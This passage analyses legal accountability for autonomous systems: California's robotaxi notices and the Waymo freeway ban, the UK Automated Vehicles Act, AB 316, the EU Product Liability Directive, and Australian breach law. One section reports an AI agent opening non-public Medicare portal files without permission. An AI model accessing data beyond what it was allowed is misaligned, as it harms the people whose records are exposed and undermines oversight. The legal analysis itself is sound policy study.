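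The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), sets no fine for the violation, although many headlines called these notices tickets. Under the law, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported critics' complaint that the law didn't specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass one on. Under the regulations, a company that misses the deadline for passing on a notice can now lose its permit, but the DMV decides what happens to a company that receives one. Groveman said the DMV might restrict or suspend a permit if a manufacturer couldn't correct a problem or kept repeating it.

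The missing fine matters less than it seems to, because a company of Alphabet's size would hardly notice another $65,000 a year. For many human drivers, too, the more serious part of a ticket is its effect on their licence, which a Californian can lose after collecting four points within a year. The notices are meant to work in a similar way, by giving the DMV a record to act on. But there is no set number of notices at which a manufacturer loses its permit, so their effect depends on how willing the DMV is to act.

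Accountability also depends on what the DMV is told. Under the procedure in its memo, the manufacturer passes the notice to the DMV, and the memo mentions no copy from the police, so a company could be tempted to withhold one. A company in California has already been accused of hiding the worst part of an incident. In October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human driver.

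The DMV can now request video from a stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. It can also send a manufacturer a "Preliminary Information Notice" (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026) and act against one that doesn't respond. These powers make it harder for a manufacturer to give a selective account, but only if the DMV knows there is something to ask about.

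### Getting a fleet to change

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV got the company to agree to halve its fleet because it had no power to order a reduction. The new regulations let it limit the number of cars, their hours, the areas and types of road they use, and the weather they drive in, and let it require a person on board. A manufacturer that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data describing how it fixed the problem.

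The California DMV used these powers against Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May because its cars kept driving into construction zones. It recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

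CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV imposed the ban because the cars had entered active construction zones again even after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV did not say that police notices had led to the ban, so the ban is evidence of what the DMV can do with its permit powers, but we can learn little from it about AB 1777.

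A correction to a fleet can reach every car at once, which is an advantage over the railway's chatbot, whose apology to one cyclist did nothing for the next. But the correction has to cover the right situations. In 2021 a test car from another company, Pony.AI, hit a road divider after its software mistook a tiny rounding error for a fault in its location and switched itself off. Pony.AI corrected the code, and federal regulators accepted the repair. Construction zones are harder because no two look alike. A driver told once to keep out of a coned-off lane will recognise the next one, but a few months after the recall Waymo's cars sometimes did not. Waymo and its fleet together responded to the breach, as norm sensitivity requires, but the response was incomplete.

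Waymo could object that the ban makes people less safe. It says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer that cause injuries. These are the company's own figures, but an analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that its crash rate per mile is falling. If passengers switch to taxis with human drivers, some who would otherwise have been safe may be hurt. That harm matters, but a low average crash rate does little to reassure the people working behind the cones, who rely on every driver to stay out. The restriction is also narrow, since Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

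The California DMV's authority stops at the state line, but Waymo also suspended its freeway service in Arizona, Florida and Texas. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing freeways could change the length and cost of rides, and therefore how Waymo compares with Uber or Lyft. That gives Waymo a stronger reason to fix the problem than a fine would.

State senator Dave Cortese wants more attention paid to the people who supervise the cars remotely. "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" he asks in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. His bill would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor. AB 1777 already requires a manufacturer to have someone who can answer an emergency worker within 30 seconds and immobilise the car. An operator who watches too many cars to know what any of them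 is doing would be an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone. A strength of AB 1777 is therefore that the notice goes to the manufacturer, however the remote operator behaved.

### The British answer

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs government authorisation before it can drive itself on British roads. Each authorisation names a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how the car drives. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must be of good repute and able to pay for its obligations. The car must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so the Act does not demand perfect conformity. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

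Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if a person who drove that way would have committed an offence. The Act uses this hypothetical driver to identify the breach, but the company must answer for it.

Some authorised cars will have a person on board, called the user-in-charge, who is in a position to take over. She has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If it runs a red light while she is looking out of the window, she has committed no driving offence. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and seat belts, and must stay fit to drive. If a journey will have no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it.

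The immunity is close to a direct legal remedy for the moral crumple zone, since it stops prosecutors from pursuing the nearest human merely because she is there. But if the car issues a demand to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again once the allowed time runs out, whether or not she has taken the wheel. The pilots of Air France 447 got into trouble at a similar handover. How fair the British rule is will depend on how much warning cars give and how well people respond after an hour of doing nothing.

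If a car commits an infraction, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, require it to put things right for those affected, or fine it. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information commits a crime, and its senior managers can be guilty too. The Cruise affair shows why Parliament might want such an offence. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame, which should make it easier for engineers and operators to speak openly.

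An injured person can be compensated without waiting for any of this. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Most of the 2024 Act still depends on regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It is therefore not yet known how well the Act's rules on who answers for self-driving cars will work.

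### Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm?

The San Bruno U-turn hurt nobody. When someone does get hurt, the DMV can restrict the company's permit, but the victim has to file a claim or sue for compensation. Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

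AB 316 is broader than Utah's rule, which covers only consumer protection claims about generative AI. It would apply to a taxi, a care robot or a chatbot, and to both the company that built the system and the one that deployed it. But a defendant may still raise every other defence, including that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

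That limits what AB 316 can do about the responsibility gap. If the robot that the care home's resident fell over were operating in California, its developer could not argue that the robot chose that passage by itself. But the developer could argue, on nearly the same facts, that no careful developer would have foreseen a robot in that passage at that moment, and this might succeed if the resident was suing for negligence. AB 316 usefully stops a company from blaming its product, but it doesn't make the company liable for what it could not reasonably have prevented.

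### When software is a defective product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with that problem more directly, because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Under the old directive, lawyers could dispute whether a program with no physical form was a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that supplies the software inside someone else's robot can also be liable, as the maker of a component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from the importer or the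 manufacturer's EU representative, and in some cases from a company that stored and shipped the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If the care home were in the EU and had bought its robot after the deadline, the resident could argue that a robot meant for frail people should not learn to prefer passages where they might step out of a side room. The developer could reply that a slow robot that stops for obstacles is as safe as anyone can expect. The judge would have to decide how safe the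 robot should have been, without needing to know what anyone at the company had foreseen.

The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This in effect reverses Matthias's argument about learning machines, because it makes the decision to sell such a machine a reason for the manufacturer to pay.

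A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It therefore has a reason to keep correcting a system after the sale. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer of neural networks might try to use it, but showing that nobody could have discovered a defect is much harder than showing that its own tests missed it.

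### Easier proof, but not for every kind of harm

The resident still has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the one caused the other. She can't inspect the software, and she may not understand it if she could. The directive helps her in several steps:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
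2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If she has shown a defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that it did so.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, especially because the product is technically complex, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

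These presumptions shift the work of explaining the accident to the manufacturer, which has the logs and the engineers, but the manufacturer can rebut each of them. If the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the resident gets no compensation under the directive, however badly she was hurt.

The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone isn't grounds for a claim either. Claims under the directive are mainly against the manufacturer, and national law still governs a claim that the care home was careless in using the robot. The European Commission had proposed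 another directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

An EU directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act altogether. If a state misses the deadline, a person injured there can't rely on the directive itself against a private manufacturer. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim against the state for being late. That would be a poor substitute for the court-ordered disclosure and the presumptions she needs in her case against the manufacturer.

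### An agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Opening a file without permission breaches a norm even if nobody misuses the contents. The breach is more like the illegal U-turn than the broken hip, except that no officer could have watched it happen.

The operator of a portal can see requests in its logs, but can't necessarily tell whether an AI agent made them, or whose agent it was. The operator may therefore not know that it has a grievance. The developer has its own records of what its agent did, but may have reasons not to disclose a breach. Whether anyone is held accountable can depend on whether the developer notices the breach and reports it.

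Under the data breach scheme in Australian privacy law, an organisation that holds personal information must tell the people affected and the Information Commissioner if someone gains unauthorised access to it and serious harm is likely. The organisation has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If a company's AI agent opened the files, the scheme doesn't require that company to tell the organisation that held them. If the organisation hasn't noticed the access, it has no suspected breach to assess, and the 30 days don't begin.

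Ministers and officials answer to the Australian parliament for public services, and senators can question officials about them in committee. Officials can explain how a portal protected its files and when they learned that an AI agent had opened them, but not why the agent did it, because only its developer has that evidence. A committee can invite a foreign developer to appear, but it would find it hard to compel engineers who live abroad or to obtain records kept there, so parliament may learn very little about why the agent acted as it did.

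Criminal law is poorly suited to cases where an AI agent accesses restricted data without authorisation. The Australian offence requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A developer that gave its agent a different task may not have intended the access at all. A legislature could instead make it an offence to run an agent without reasonable precautions, and prosecutors would then need to prove only that the company had failed to take them.

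Claims for compensation would also be limited. The EU's directive does not provide compensation for a breach of privacy alone. If an agent opened someone's records and she sued its developer in California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent acted on its own. She would still have to show that she was harmed and that the developer breached a duty to her.

### Comparing the designs

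The arrangements differ most in how far the person or body that demands an answer can also get the system changed:

| | Who answers | To whom | Is fault needed? | How a sanction leads to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1777 and the DMV's regulations | The company that equipped the car to drive itself | The DMV, after a police notice | No, an alleged violation is enough for a notice | The DMV can restrict the permit until the company shows that it has fixed the problem |
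| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised self-driving entity, or the licensed operator | The government | No, an infraction is enough for a compliance notice | The government can order a correction, fine the company or suspend the authorisation |
| AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI system | The injured person, in court | It depends on the claim | Indirectly, if paying damages costs more than fixing the system |
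| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or others such as the importer | The injured person, in court | No, but the product must be defective | Indirectly, through damages and liability for missing safety updates |
| Australian data breach scheme | The organisation that held the data | The people affected and the Information Commissioner | No | It can lead the organisation to secure its portal, but does not reach the agent |

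The permit schemes seem the most likely to change a system, because the regulator can keep a restriction in place until the company shows that the correction works. A court that awards damages usually leaves the company to decide whether to change anything. But the permit schemes do little for injured people. The DMV's right to an explanation from Cruise did not give the same right to the pedestrian whom the company's car dragged. A country that wants compensation as well as safer cars needs both kinds of law, as Britain recognised when it kept the insurer's duty to pay alongside the new authorisation system.

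Neither kind transfers easily to an agent that uses other people's websites. The DMV could bar Waymo from the freeways because Waymo needs a permit to drive there, but an AI agent needs no permit to open a web page. Lawmakers could require developers to report such breaches to site owners, which would be simpler than licensing every agent and would at least let owners ask for an explanation. Owners would also need a way to check the reports. A police officer can copy a car's number plate onto the notice, but a portal's operator has no equally reliable way to tell whose agent has opened a file.
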